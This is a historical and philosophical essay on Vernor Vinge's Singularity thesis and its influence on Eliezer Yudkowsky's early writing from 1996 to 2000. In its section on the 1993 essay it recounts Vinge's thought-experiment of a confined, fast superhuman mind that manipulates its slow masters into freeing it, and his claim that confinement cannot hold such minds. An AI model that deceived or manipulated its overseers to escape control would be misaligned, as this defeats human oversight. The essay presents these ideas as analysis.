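# Vernor Vinge's unpredictable Singularity and Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing, 1996 to 2000

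## Vinge, Yudkowsky and the evidence that one influenced the other

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction writer. He argued that people would soon create minds smarter than human, and that the models people use to foresee the future would then fail. He called this the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) took up the idea as a teenager, wrote about it at length from 1996, and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Many later writers use "Singularity" for a general speed-up of technology, but Yudkowsky defended Vinge's meaning.

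The evidence that Vinge influenced Yudkowsky includes Yudkowsky's 1998 description of how he came across the idea, as well as the resemblance between their views. His account needs checking against the texts and their dates, because he wrote it about two years after the event and some later writers describe it differently.

### The two men, the mailing list and the institute

Vinge grew up in Okemos, Michigan, and took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971, according to the biographical note in his *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993). The author biography in Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* mistakenly gives him a doctorate in computer science, a field he moved into in the mid-1970s. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006) reports that he taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University for almost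 30 years. In 1962, his last year of high school, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with a direct link to a computer. He died in March 2024. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), which a science fiction blog published the next day, credits him with influencing almost every part of the field.

Yudkowsky had no academic position, and the science journalist John Horgan notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he never attended college. He was born on 11 September 1979, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so he was 17 when he announced his first essay on the Singularity and 20 when the institute began. He later stopped using the word "Singularity" because, he told Horgan, it had collected too many incompatible meanings.

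Yudkowsky announced and defended these early essays on the Extropians list, the email forum of a transhumanist movement. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The list's members argued about life extension, nanotechnology and "uploading", the transfer of a mind into a computer. Much of the evidence about Yudkowsky's first years comes from the list's archive. Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed the institute, had treated the posts from before 1998 as private. A commenter under his *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) pointed out that the public archive also holds posts from 1996 and 1997, and shared a copy of the archive.

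The Singularity Institute was founded on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines, its founders were Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). On its tax forms, the institute said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humans. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

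### The texts in order

Vinge had published everything relevant before Yudkowsky published anything. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". His best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly different version that winter.

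| Date | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|
| January 1983 | Vinge | "First Word", an opinion column of 711 words in *Omni* |
| May–August 1986 | Vinge | *Marooned in Realtime*, a novel, first as a serial in *Analog* and then as a paperback |
| 1987 | Vinge | *True Names and Other Dangers*, five stories with commentary by the author |
| 1992 | Vinge | *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel with godlike superhuman minds called Powers |
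| 30–31 March 1993 | Vinge | "The Coming Technological Singularity", a symposium paper |
| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky | "Staring into the Singularity", an essay on his own web page |
| 7 September 1998 | Yudkowsky | "Coding a Transhuman AI", a half-finished design for an AI that improves itself |
| 7 September 1998 | Yudkowsky | "Singularity Analysis", a set of guesses about life after the Singularity |
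| September 1999 to 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky | "The Plan to Singularity", a strategy for getting there, at first under the title "Creating the Singularity" |

Kirkus Reviews gives *Marooned in Realtime* a release date of 1 September 1986, but the story had been appearing in *Analog* since May. When Yudkowsky announced "The Plan to Singularity" in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), its table of contents included a section on starting a Singularity Institute. Eight months later, when the institute existed, he marked large parts of the document obsolete.

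Yudkowsky could have encountered any of the five Vinge texts by 1996. The order of publication allows for influence but doesn't show which text it came from.

### Yudkowsky's account of 7 September 1998

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a short essay posted to the Extropians list on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky described giving up old dreams for a larger one. As a boy, he wrote, he had wanted to speed up his mind, live indefinitely and walk through his favourite fictional worlds as an upload. Then he borrowed a copy of "True Names" from a library. In the second paragraph of page 47, he read that human history would one day reach a kind of singularity, where "extrapolation breaks down" and only new models would work. He recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew what he would do with the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity",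 though by the time of the 1998 essay he thought large chunks of it were wrong.

Since he announced that essay on 18 November 1996, the library visit probably falls in the summer of 1996, when he was 16.

In the same post, Yudkowsky names a book he had grown up with, Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), a journalist's account of cryonics, space colonies, mind uploading and the people who believed in them. He says Vinge's sentence displaced the dreams the book had given him. Elsewhere he has credited Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about self-reference, formal systems and minds, with influencing his thinking about intelligence.

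"True Names" can refer to Vinge's 1981 novella about hackers in a shared virtual world or to the 1987 collection that reprints it with four other stories. Yudkowsky meant the collection, since he cites *True Names and Other Dangers* in full at the top of his post. The sentence that caught his attention comes from Vinge's commentary on "Bookworm, Run!", not from the novella. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* gives the same source.

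The page number fits "Bookworm, Run!", which Vinge lists first among the contents, at 14,000 words. At 300 to 350 words to a paperback page, the story would fill 40 to 47 pages, so if the book follows the order of his list, it ends around page 47. The wording also fits the story, which is about wiring a brain to a computer. Leggiere's *True Names...And Other Dangers* (1998), a review of the collection, reproduces the lines that lead up to the famous sentence. In them Vinge says that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and fallen into an abyss. Vinge later said he had planned to follow the chimpanzee story with "the important story, the one with a human hero".

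One detail in Yudkowsky's recollection is slightly off. He opens with lines about interstellar empires and effective immortality that he attributes to the collection's foreword. The Barnes & Noble excerpt from the publisher's 2001 reprint of Vinge's stories shows that nearly the same lines are in the note before "Bookworm, Run!", though the passage then continues differently. Vinge may have revised it, or Yudkowsky may have used "foreword" loosely for an introductory note. In either case, he was evidently quoting from the book, so the discrepancy doesn't make it less likely that he had it.

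It is harder to tell whether the 1993 essay influenced Yudkowsky. He does not mention it in the 1996 announcement, the 1998 recollection, or a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, printed in March 2000. His letter, which he reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), again quotes page 47 of the collection, this time at greater length, as the place where Vinge introduced the term.

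The first dated sign that Yudkowsky was answering Vinge directly comes from the Singularity Colloquium, a 1998 online exchange about Vinge's version of the Singularity. Yudkowsky's *SITE: Singularity Analysis* (1998) grew out of that exchange, and its contents list marks one part as a response to Vinge and others as responses to the philosophers Max More and Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Anyone taking part had good reason to read Vinge's 1993 essay, so Yudkowsky had probably read it by September 1998. He could easily have read it two years earlier, but nothing he wrote in these posts settles whether he did.

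There are reasons both to doubt and to trust Yudkowsky's story of the library book. It reads like a conversion story, and the post that tells it argues that a good philosophy should override one's wishes, a theme well served by an account of being suddenly won over by one sentence. But the sentence, the page and the interval before a dated essay can all be checked, and they hold up. He also told the story at his own expense, to explain why his first essay had been wrong. There is no other witness to the library visit itself.

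### What counts as evidence of influence

The most direct evidence of influence is acknowledgement. Yudkowsky credited Vinge in 1998 and again in 2000, to different readers but with the same page reference. He also credited him in *Singularity debate: King James version* (1998), a biblical parody of the quarrels on the list, in which the Singularity reveals itself to "Vinge, a mathematician". In an earlier verse, each man sees it "as if he himself had invented it". This is a reason for caution, because many people on the list had been passing the same idea around for years, and a participant might not remember who gave it to him.

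In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), Yudkowsky thanks Max More for prompting the work, so More, rather than Vinge, was its immediate cause. More had doubted that an AI of human ability would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky tried to list the principles that would decide the question, then realised the list should be its own document.

In the letter of March 2000, Yudkowsky inaccurately credits Vinge as the first to use "Singularity" about the future. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported in 1958 that John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity", meaning the effect of ever faster technical progress. Yudkowsky rejects that same sense in his letter as a later corruption. The 1987 collection was also not Vinge's own first use of the term, since his *Omni* column came out four years earlier.

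Borrowed words are easy to find, but some are better evidence than others. "Singularity" on its own proves little, because Yudkowsky assumed that readers of the list already knew the term. When he announced his essay in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he addressed anyone who had ever heard the words "Transhuman" or "Singularity", and he did not name Vinge. "Power" is better evidence, because Vinge had given this ordinary word a special meaning in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. By 1998 Yudkowsky was using it in that sense without explanation, and one of the joking subtitles of "Coding a Transhuman AI" is about how to build a Power "in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky refers by name to that novel and to *Marooned in Realtime*, so by then he knew the fiction well.

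A shared argument is stronger evidence of influence than shared vocabulary, but two people can reach the same argument separately or take it from a common source. In the letter of 2000, Yudkowsky says that the opening pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep* show how minds with enhanced intelligence become better at enhancing intelligence. Years later, he described the same loop to Horgan and credited it to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Both credits may be right, since a novel can make vivid an argument that someone else stated first, and a reader may find the older statement only afterwards. The argument's presence in Yudkowsky's early work is therefore weak evidence of Vinge's influence in particular, and the case for that influence depends mainly on the explicit credit.

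The most demanding test of influence is whether Yudkowsky's conclusions depend on Vinge's claim that prediction fails. According to the 1996 announcement, the essay "explains the futility of discussing Life After Singularity". That conclusion depends on Vinge's claim, because if people could foresee what superhuman minds would do, there would be a point in discussing it. The announcement also offers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which is to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. This does not follow from unpredictability, because not knowing what will happen afterwards does not by itself give a reason to hurry and might give a reason to wait.

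Yudkowsky needed a further premise about value to reach that conclusion, and he did not get it from page 47. His own post of September 1998 supports this. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out their taking humans apart for spare atoms. Even so, he wrote, his commitment to the Singularity barely changed as the probabilities of the various outcomes ranged from 0% to 90%. Reading Vinge caused him, by his own account, to devote his life to the Singularity, but his justification for doing so came from elsewhere.

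### How other writers describe the link

Yudkowsky named a different text as his source, but journalists have tended to start from the 1993 paper, a natural guess since it is the text most people cite. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2010 Canadian magazine feature, Maisonneuve writes that Vinge launched the idea at the NASA symposium and that Yudkowsky picked it up from there.

The same article says that Yudkowsky set up the institute in 2000 with "a programmer called Tyler Emerson". But Emerson joined as executive director in March 2004, according to Timelines, and the co-founders were the two Atkinses. The article also describes the early institute as essentially an email list called SL4. The list existed and drew on much the same circle as the Extropians, but its first message dates from 6 February 2000, more than five months before the institute was founded.

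Horgan admitted to a different mistake. When he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word famous. Yudkowsky's first essay predates that book by nine years. He also disagreed with Kurzweil, and told Horgan that extending a graph of technological progress past the point of smarter-than-human AI is "just plain weird", because such an AI would break the graph. That objection is close to the sentence on page 47.

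Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* makes a broader claim, crediting Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 with most of the ideas now debated by rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's later blogging. This may well be fair as a comparison of ideas, but the piece leaves out the 1987 commentary, the only text with first-hand testimony that it influenced Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk stops in 1993, three years before Yudkowsky's essay, so it doesn't cover how the idea reached him.

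Readers inside the movement generally identify the library book correctly. One of them, commenting on another post in the same series, Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far*, assumed that Yudkowsky read "True Names" first. The commenter suggested that he might have arrived at the idea of Friendly AI several years sooner if he had met the Singularity through *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose villain, the Blight, is a superintelligence that threatens a whole galactic civilisation. The dates count against this. Yudkowsky discussed the Blight in "Singularity Analysis" in September 1998, and the same month he said he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical. Timelines places his change of mind on that point between 2000 and 2003.

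## Vinge's claim that the world after superhuman minds cannot be predicted

The sentence that Yudkowsky read on page 47 was one version of a claim Vinge had been making in public since 1982. That year he first used the word "singularity" for it, on a panel at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, as he recalled in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview. In 2001 he summarized his reasoning on the panel for the magazine *Locus*, in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its entry *Singularity*. He said that if people ever built a machine with human intelligence, things would soon be very different, and because the creative impetus would no longer come from people, the result would be "in some sense unknowable". Over the years he sometimes kept the words "in some sense" and sometimes dropped them.

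### From the black hole to the opaque wall

In his January 1983 *Omni* column, Vinge called the creation of intelligences greater than our own a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He wrote that novelists could therefore no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He thought an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

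The comparison with a black hole can be read in two ways. It may refer to the centre, where physicists' equations stop giving meaningful answers, a breakdown they call a singularity. Or it may refer to the event horizon, a boundary from behind which no signal can reach an outside observer. A better theory might replace the equations that fail at the centre, but it would not let a signal out past the horizon.

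Vinge's word "impenetrable" suggests the horizon. His 1987 commentary suggests the failed theory, since he wrote that people would have to apply new models. In the 1993 symposium paper, Vinge said that "our models must be discarded". In a revised version from the same year, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he changed this to "our old models", which again leaves room for new ones. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he meant a singularity in the mathematical sense of a place where some regularity fails, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

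By 1993 Vinge was using the difficulty for novelists as part of his evidence. He wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. Even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to beings who were no longer human.

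Vinge had met this problem himself as a beginning writer. He never wrote his planned sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first amplified human, but he once tried a similar story, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it. According to Vinge's afterword, included in Barnes & Noble's excerpt, Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge gives no date, but Campbell died in 1971, so the rejection came more than a decade before the panel.

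Vinge concluded that an author should keep supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that a superman could also be senile, an idea a television comedy had used. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, other authors have avoided the problem in similar ways, such as telling the story through animals or through people whom the transformation leaves untouched.

Campbell's verdict was about fiction, and applying it to forecasting requires further argument. A novelist has to supply a superhuman character's conversation, motives and plans for a whole book, while a forecaster can make do with a few broad statements, such as that the mind would need energy. The experience of science-fiction writers is therefore good evidence that the future had become hard to depict, but much weaker evidence that nobody could say anything true about it.

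### What Vinge took from von Neumann and Good

In the 1993 essay Vinge quotes John von Neumann and I. J. Good. He seems to have read Good only after forming the idea himself, since he told *Reason* that he didn't find Good's 1965 paper until "probably the 1990s". He told *Locus* that he had looked into precursors for the NASA talk. In the 2001 afterword he gave his predecessors more credit, describing his thinking in the 1960s as a product of ideas that Good and others, among them the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, had put into circulation.

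Von Neumann had used the word "singularity" before Vinge. In the remark that Ulam reported, he described an approaching singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He took that idea from Gunther Stent's book about the end of progress, *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969).

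Speaking to *Locus*, Vinge also credited von Neumann with the view that the future would become unknowable. Ulam's sentence is only about a way of life ending, and people can sometimes foresee what will follow, as a farmer can when his valley is about to be flooded for a reservoir.

In the classic statement of the mechanism, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

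Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". Such a machine would not be a human tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a little unfair to Good, whose proviso about docility shows that he had noticed the problem, though he did not develop the point. Vinge's objection here is about control. The claim that people could not predict what came next is his own addition, since neither Good nor von Neumann makes it in the passages he quotes.

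### Four claims under one name

Vinge's 1993 essay combines four claims about the future: it will come fast, and humans will be unable to control, predict or understand it. Any of these could be true without the others. An explosion is fast, but a demolition engineer can predict where the rubble will fall. Nobody controls an eclipse, yet astronomers predict eclipses to the second. Seismologists cannot say when an earthquake will strike but can explain it afterwards. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone understood the tides.

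| Claim | Meaning | Support in the 1993 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Superhuman minds make progress much faster | An argument about how minds solve problems |
| Loss of control | People can no longer steer or stop events | Arguments about competition and confinement; the comparison with rabbits |
| Unpredictability | People cannot foresee what will happen | The experience of novelists; the comparison with the rise of humankind |
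| Incomprehension | People cannot make sense of events even afterwards | Comparisons with animals, above all with a dog |

Vinge's fullest argument is about how fast the change would be. He says that animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would gain a comparable lead over people, and because they could also produce still smarter machines, each round would take less time than the one before. He calls this an analogy, but it includes a mechanism that one can examine, for instance by asking how much of invention is simulation and how much is waiting for an experiment to finish.

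He also argues that people would lose control of such a mind. He says rules and confinement would not hold it, and competition between nations and companies would defeat any ban. Whether or not these arguments are right, they don't require an unforeseeable future, because people can lose control of something and still predict what it will do.

Vinge offers much less on prediction. He asks what happens a month or two after the event, or a day or two, and answers, "I have only analogies to point to", naming the rise of humankind. That analogy shows that a new kind of mind can transform the planet in ways that nothing in earlier animal history would have suggested, but not that the transformation defied prediction, because no animal was trying to predict it.

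Vinge offers only analogies to support the claim that people would fail to understand even afterwards. In his afterword he says that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but that such extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. He told Reason that events past the Singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. These comparisons concern understanding as well as prediction, since a dog can live with a television all its life and never learn what it is. The 1993 essay closes with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it outgrows human comprehension, which restates the claim without defending it.

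### A dog's mind at high speed

In his 1993 essay, Vinge distinguishes two ways a mind might exceed a human one, which he calls weak and strong superhumanity.

A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge imagines a prisoner confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He says that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, one week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge adds that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

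This mind has human thoughts, only sooner, so it need not contain anything a human couldn't understand. A patient reader with a full transcript could follow any part of those thoughts, but never all of them.

Strong superhumanity is harder to describe, as Vinge admits, and he approaches it from below. Suppose someone runs a dog's mind at very high speed. Would a thousand years of dog life add up to any human insight? At the prisoner's speed those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the reader is meant to feel that they would be nine wasted hours. The dog lacks something that extra time cannot supply. Vinge then remarks that a cleverly rewired dog might do better, which shows that he thinks the missing ingredient is the structure of the mind. (He cut this remark from the revised version.)

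The dog example makes it believable that a mind can have a limit to what it can understand, but it doesn't show whether humans have such a limit or whether superhuman minds would lie beyond it. People may already have the abilities that dogs lack, such as language and abstract thought, and need only time and memory to follow the rest. Vinge's critics raised this objection in 1998.

The distinction also matters for the four claims. Weak superhumanity is enough for speed and for the loss of control, which is the subject of Vinge's prisoner argument. Incomprehension requires the strong kind. Unpredictability is mild with the weak kind and severe with the strong. A fast human-like mind would be very hard to forecast, but the obstacle is familiar, since a European in the year 1000 would have had the same difficulty forecasting the next thousand years. Vinge believed that most speculation about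 superintelligence mistakenly assumed the weak kind.

### The argument, premise by premise

Vinge never set his reasoning out in steps. One can reconstruct it from the essay as follows:

1. People will create minds more intelligent than their own, whether as computers, as large networks together with their users, through close links between people and machines, or by improving the brain biologically.
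2. Those minds, and no longer people, will drive events.
3. They will make still better minds, until the minds driving events differ from human ones in kind.
4. No mind can foresee what a mind better in kind than itself will do.
5. People therefore cannot foresee events after that point.

Vinge relies on steady improvements in computer hardware to make such minds possible, and he says three of his four routes to them largely depend on it. He takes the possibility of failure seriously. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines, and some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume. If so, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

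Vinge thinks competition would lead to superhuman minds driving progress, since anyone who holds back lets somebody else get there first. The idea that better minds would lead to minds of another kind is more of a guess. Good's reasoning makes it plausible that minds would keep improving, but improvement might also become harder as the easy gains run out.

The argument then depends on the premise about foresight, which Vinge does not state in this general form in the essay. The closest he comes in his work is a line in "Bookworm, Run!", where a general opposes giving the chimpanzee's implant to a man because people "can't outthink" something that is smarter by definition. But the general is a fictional character worried about winning a fight, and Campbell was talking about manuscripts. The dog, the rabbits and the flatworm are examples, and a reader may or may not generalise from them. Readers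 who treat the thesis as nearly a proof have to supply the general rule themselves.

The claim is false as a general rule, because a mind can sometimes predict what a smarter one will do. A dog knows that its owner will take it for a walk when he picks up the lead. During the 1998 debate Hal Finney, a contributor to the Extropians list, pointed out that even ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour, and suggested that people might be able to do the same with superhuman minds. Actuaries forecast how many of a million policyholders will die next year without being cleverer than all of them. The dog and the actuary rely on a regularity, such as a habit or an average, and do not need to follow anyone's reasoning.

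It is true, more narrowly, that a mind cannot predict in full an idea that it is unable to think of. Anyone who could write out today the proof that a mathematician will find next year would already have the proof, and the same goes for a design or a plan. This supports part of Vinge's claim, because people cannot list beforehand what superhuman minds will invent. If those inventions remake the world, people will be unable to predict many other things too.

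Yet the same limit has always applied to human inventors, and nobody in 1800 could have described the transistor. By itself, the narrower rule makes the future after superhuman minds harder to predict than earlier futures were, but not unpredictable in a new way. To show a new kind of unpredictability, Vinge needs both strong superhumanity and a ceiling on human understanding, and his only support for the ceiling is the comparison with animals.

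Vinge's wording moved towards the weaker claim, though not steadily. According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he told *Wired* in 1995 that his vision was "very narrow" and, a few sentences later, that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". Replying to critics in 1998, he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, although Vinge still liked the word for some reason. In his 2005 slides, Vinge wrote "less knowable/predictable than before", but his comparison of people to flatworms in 2007 was closer to the stronger claim.

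### Merged and copied selves

In the last part of the 1993 essay, Vinge also described the world he had called unknowable. Strongly superhuman minds, he wrote, would probably communicate at many different bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He called these "essential features" of strong superhumanity, though a few pages earlier he had said it was hard to describe strong superhumanity precisely. He recommended thinking about strong superhumanity to arrive at "our best guesses" about the world after the Singularity, which implies that he did not think that world wholly unknowable.

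The two halves of the essay are consistent if Vinge claims ignorance only about what the new minds will do and describes only how they are built. Someone can know that two companies will merge without knowing what the new company will make. Vinge took a different approach in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list. He said that his two claims did not specify or restrict the form of the post-human world at all, and that he liked speculating about it. On that account, the merged selves are a conjecture offered alongside the thesis. This fits his cautious position of 1998 better than it fits the essay, where he had presented them as essential.

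The description also supports an argument that the comparison with animals does not. Vinge says that ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds that exchange small amounts of information. If selves can merge and divide, it is no longer clear whom an action harms or who has to keep a promise. People might then misjudge the later world even if they had all the facts about it. This argument does not depend on superior intelligence, because two ordinary minds that merged would raise the same puzzles.

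But the argument depends on already knowing a little about that world, so it cannot support the claim that nothing about it can be known. It also gives reason to doubt familiar concepts, but leaves open whether people could find better ones. Vinge thought they might. He expected some notions of ethics to still apply, and research on amplifying intelligence and on fast links between minds to help people understand them.

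### The forecast of 2005 to 2030

Vinge did predict when the Singularity would arrive, which is reasonably consistent with his view because he thought only the world after it was unpredictable. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he predicted it within 30 years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within 30 years for the past 30 years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

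Vinge based the range mainly on hardware. At an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected the software to take longer, with many false starts, so that machines would become self-aware only when their hardware was well past the human level. At the slow end of Moravec's range, that would happen after 2030, so Vinge's forecast depends on the hardware arriving fairly early in that range.

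Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast was wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and people would own very powerful machines that never "woke up". If the forecast was right, automation would move into higher and higher levels of work, and new ideas would spread ever faster. The decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

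Good had forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear in the twentieth century, and by the time Vinge spoke to Reason, that forecast had failed. Vinge stood by his own forecast of 2005 to 2030, noting cheerfully that he had at least been right about 2005, but allowed that the Singularity might never happen. In late 2026, with four years left, his forecast looks plausible. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at the AI company Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the gain to AI's own part in the research.

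## Powers and Zones in Vinge's fiction, and what Yudkowsky took from them

Vinge thought that nobody could describe a superhuman mind, but he wanted to write novels about the far future. He solved this problem differently in the two novels that Yudkowsky discusses. In *Marooned in Realtime*, any superhuman minds are already gone when the story begins. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, they exist, but the laws of physics keep them out of most of the galaxy.

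*A Finite Future* (2011), a review of a later Vinge novel on the publisher Tor's website, argues that the problem improved his fiction. The reviewer finds the Singularity "completely kooky" but accepts that Vinge believed in it, so before he could write about ordinary people in spaceships, he had to work out why it hadn't happened. The reviewer compares this to the formal constraints of poetry.

### How the two novels keep people in the story

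*Marooned in Realtime* uses an invention from Vinge's earlier novel *The Peace War* (1984), a sphere inside which time stops. People who enter one notice no time passing and come out years, or millions of years, later. At some point in the twenty-third century, everyone on Earth disappears except the people inside spheres, who later emerge onto an empty planet.

The survivors disagree about what happened. Some blame aliens, some think people destroyed themselves, and others believe humanity turned into something greater and left. Those who entered their spheres last have the best machines and remember the time closest to the end, but none of them saw it happen. Somebody murders one of the survivors' leaders, Marta Korolev, by stranding her in ordinary time while everyone else jumps ahead, and a detective has to find the killer. In SFmag's *Interview with Vernor Vinge* (2012), Vinge named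 Korolev as one of the two characters closest to him and recommended this novel to new readers.

Vinge therefore never has to write a superhuman character, because his characters are ordinary people who argue about whether superhumans ever existed. As the encyclopedia entry *Singularity* notes, he only implies that a Singularity took place. His murder mystery also needs an empty Earth, so the disappearance is poor evidence of what he expected in reality.

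For *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge needed superhuman minds that existed alongside people. He told SFmag that he wanted a cosmology that let his stories avoid confronting the Singularity directly. LaTorra's *Vernor Vinge*, a page on a science fiction website, says that the idea got him past a severe writer's block, and that he explained it in his introduction to "The Blabber", an earlier story with the same setting. Vinge joked to SFmag that he had had writer's block since about 1960.

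Vinge divides the galaxy into four concentric regions, the Zones of Thought. In the Unthinking Depths, around the centre, even human intelligence fails. Earth lies in the next region, the Slow Zone, where people can think normally but nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes superhuman. Farther out is the Beyond, where ships travel faster than light, machines are more intelligent, and a vast number of species use a shared network to trade and quarrel. In the outermost region, the Transcend, minds can grow into Powers.

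The story begins when human researchers in the Transcend open an ancient archive and wake the Blight, a hostile Power. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, the Blight has slept for five billion years and goes on to absorb millions of civilisations. Another Power, Old One, leaves part of its knowledge in a man named Pham Nuwen before the Blight kills it. Pham and his companions travel down to a planet near the bottom of the Beyond to find Countermeasure, the one thing that can stop the Blight. When Pham uses it, the border of the Slow Zone surges outwards and engulfs the Blight, which can no longer function there.

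The Zones explain why godlike minds have not overrun the galaxy. They also let a few travellers in one ship affect the outcome, because a Power is weak near the bottom of the Beyond. Old One speaks through Pham, and the Blight acts through people it has taken over, so Vinge does not have to show much of what a Power thinks. Even so, he opens the book by admitting that "even the omniscient viewpoint quails". *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a post on a personal blog, interprets this as Vinge wondering how to narrate a story with such minds in it.

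Vinge did not believe the Zones were real. McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, asked him why we don't see advanced aliens, and Vinge replied that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". But in his 1998 replies to critics, he called the setting a "playing field" where he could try out different possibilities. His Slow Zone stories, for instance, explore a future without superhuman intelligence, in which technical progress levels off within a few hundred years and later generations call our time the "era of failed dreams".

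### Powers, the Beyond and the Transcend in Yudkowsky's writing

The earliest dated example of Yudkowsky using this vocabulary is a quotation by one of his critics, Damien Sullivan, who posted to the Extropians list from a Caltech address. On 29 November 1996, eleven days after Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity", Sullivan (1996) quoted him in *PHIL* as writing, "The Powers are beyond our ability to comprehend." Sullivan also objected to another of Yudkowsky's terms, "Perceptual Transcends". He thought that people could in principle understand whatever a Power could.

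Sullivan also took his pen name, "Twirlip of Greymist", from the same novel. It refers to Twirlip of the Mists, an alien whose messages on the galactic network look like nonsense but turn out to be partly right. His example shows that a reader could like Vinge's fiction without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusions.

Yudkowsky could have picked up the words from the list as easily as from the novel. Sullivan discussed the Zones there on 12 November, six days before Yudkowsky's announcement. He described the Powers as civilisations from the upper part of the Beyond that had gone through the Singularity. The philosopher Max More had read the novel years earlier, in February 1993, according to his *Remembering Vernor Vinge*.

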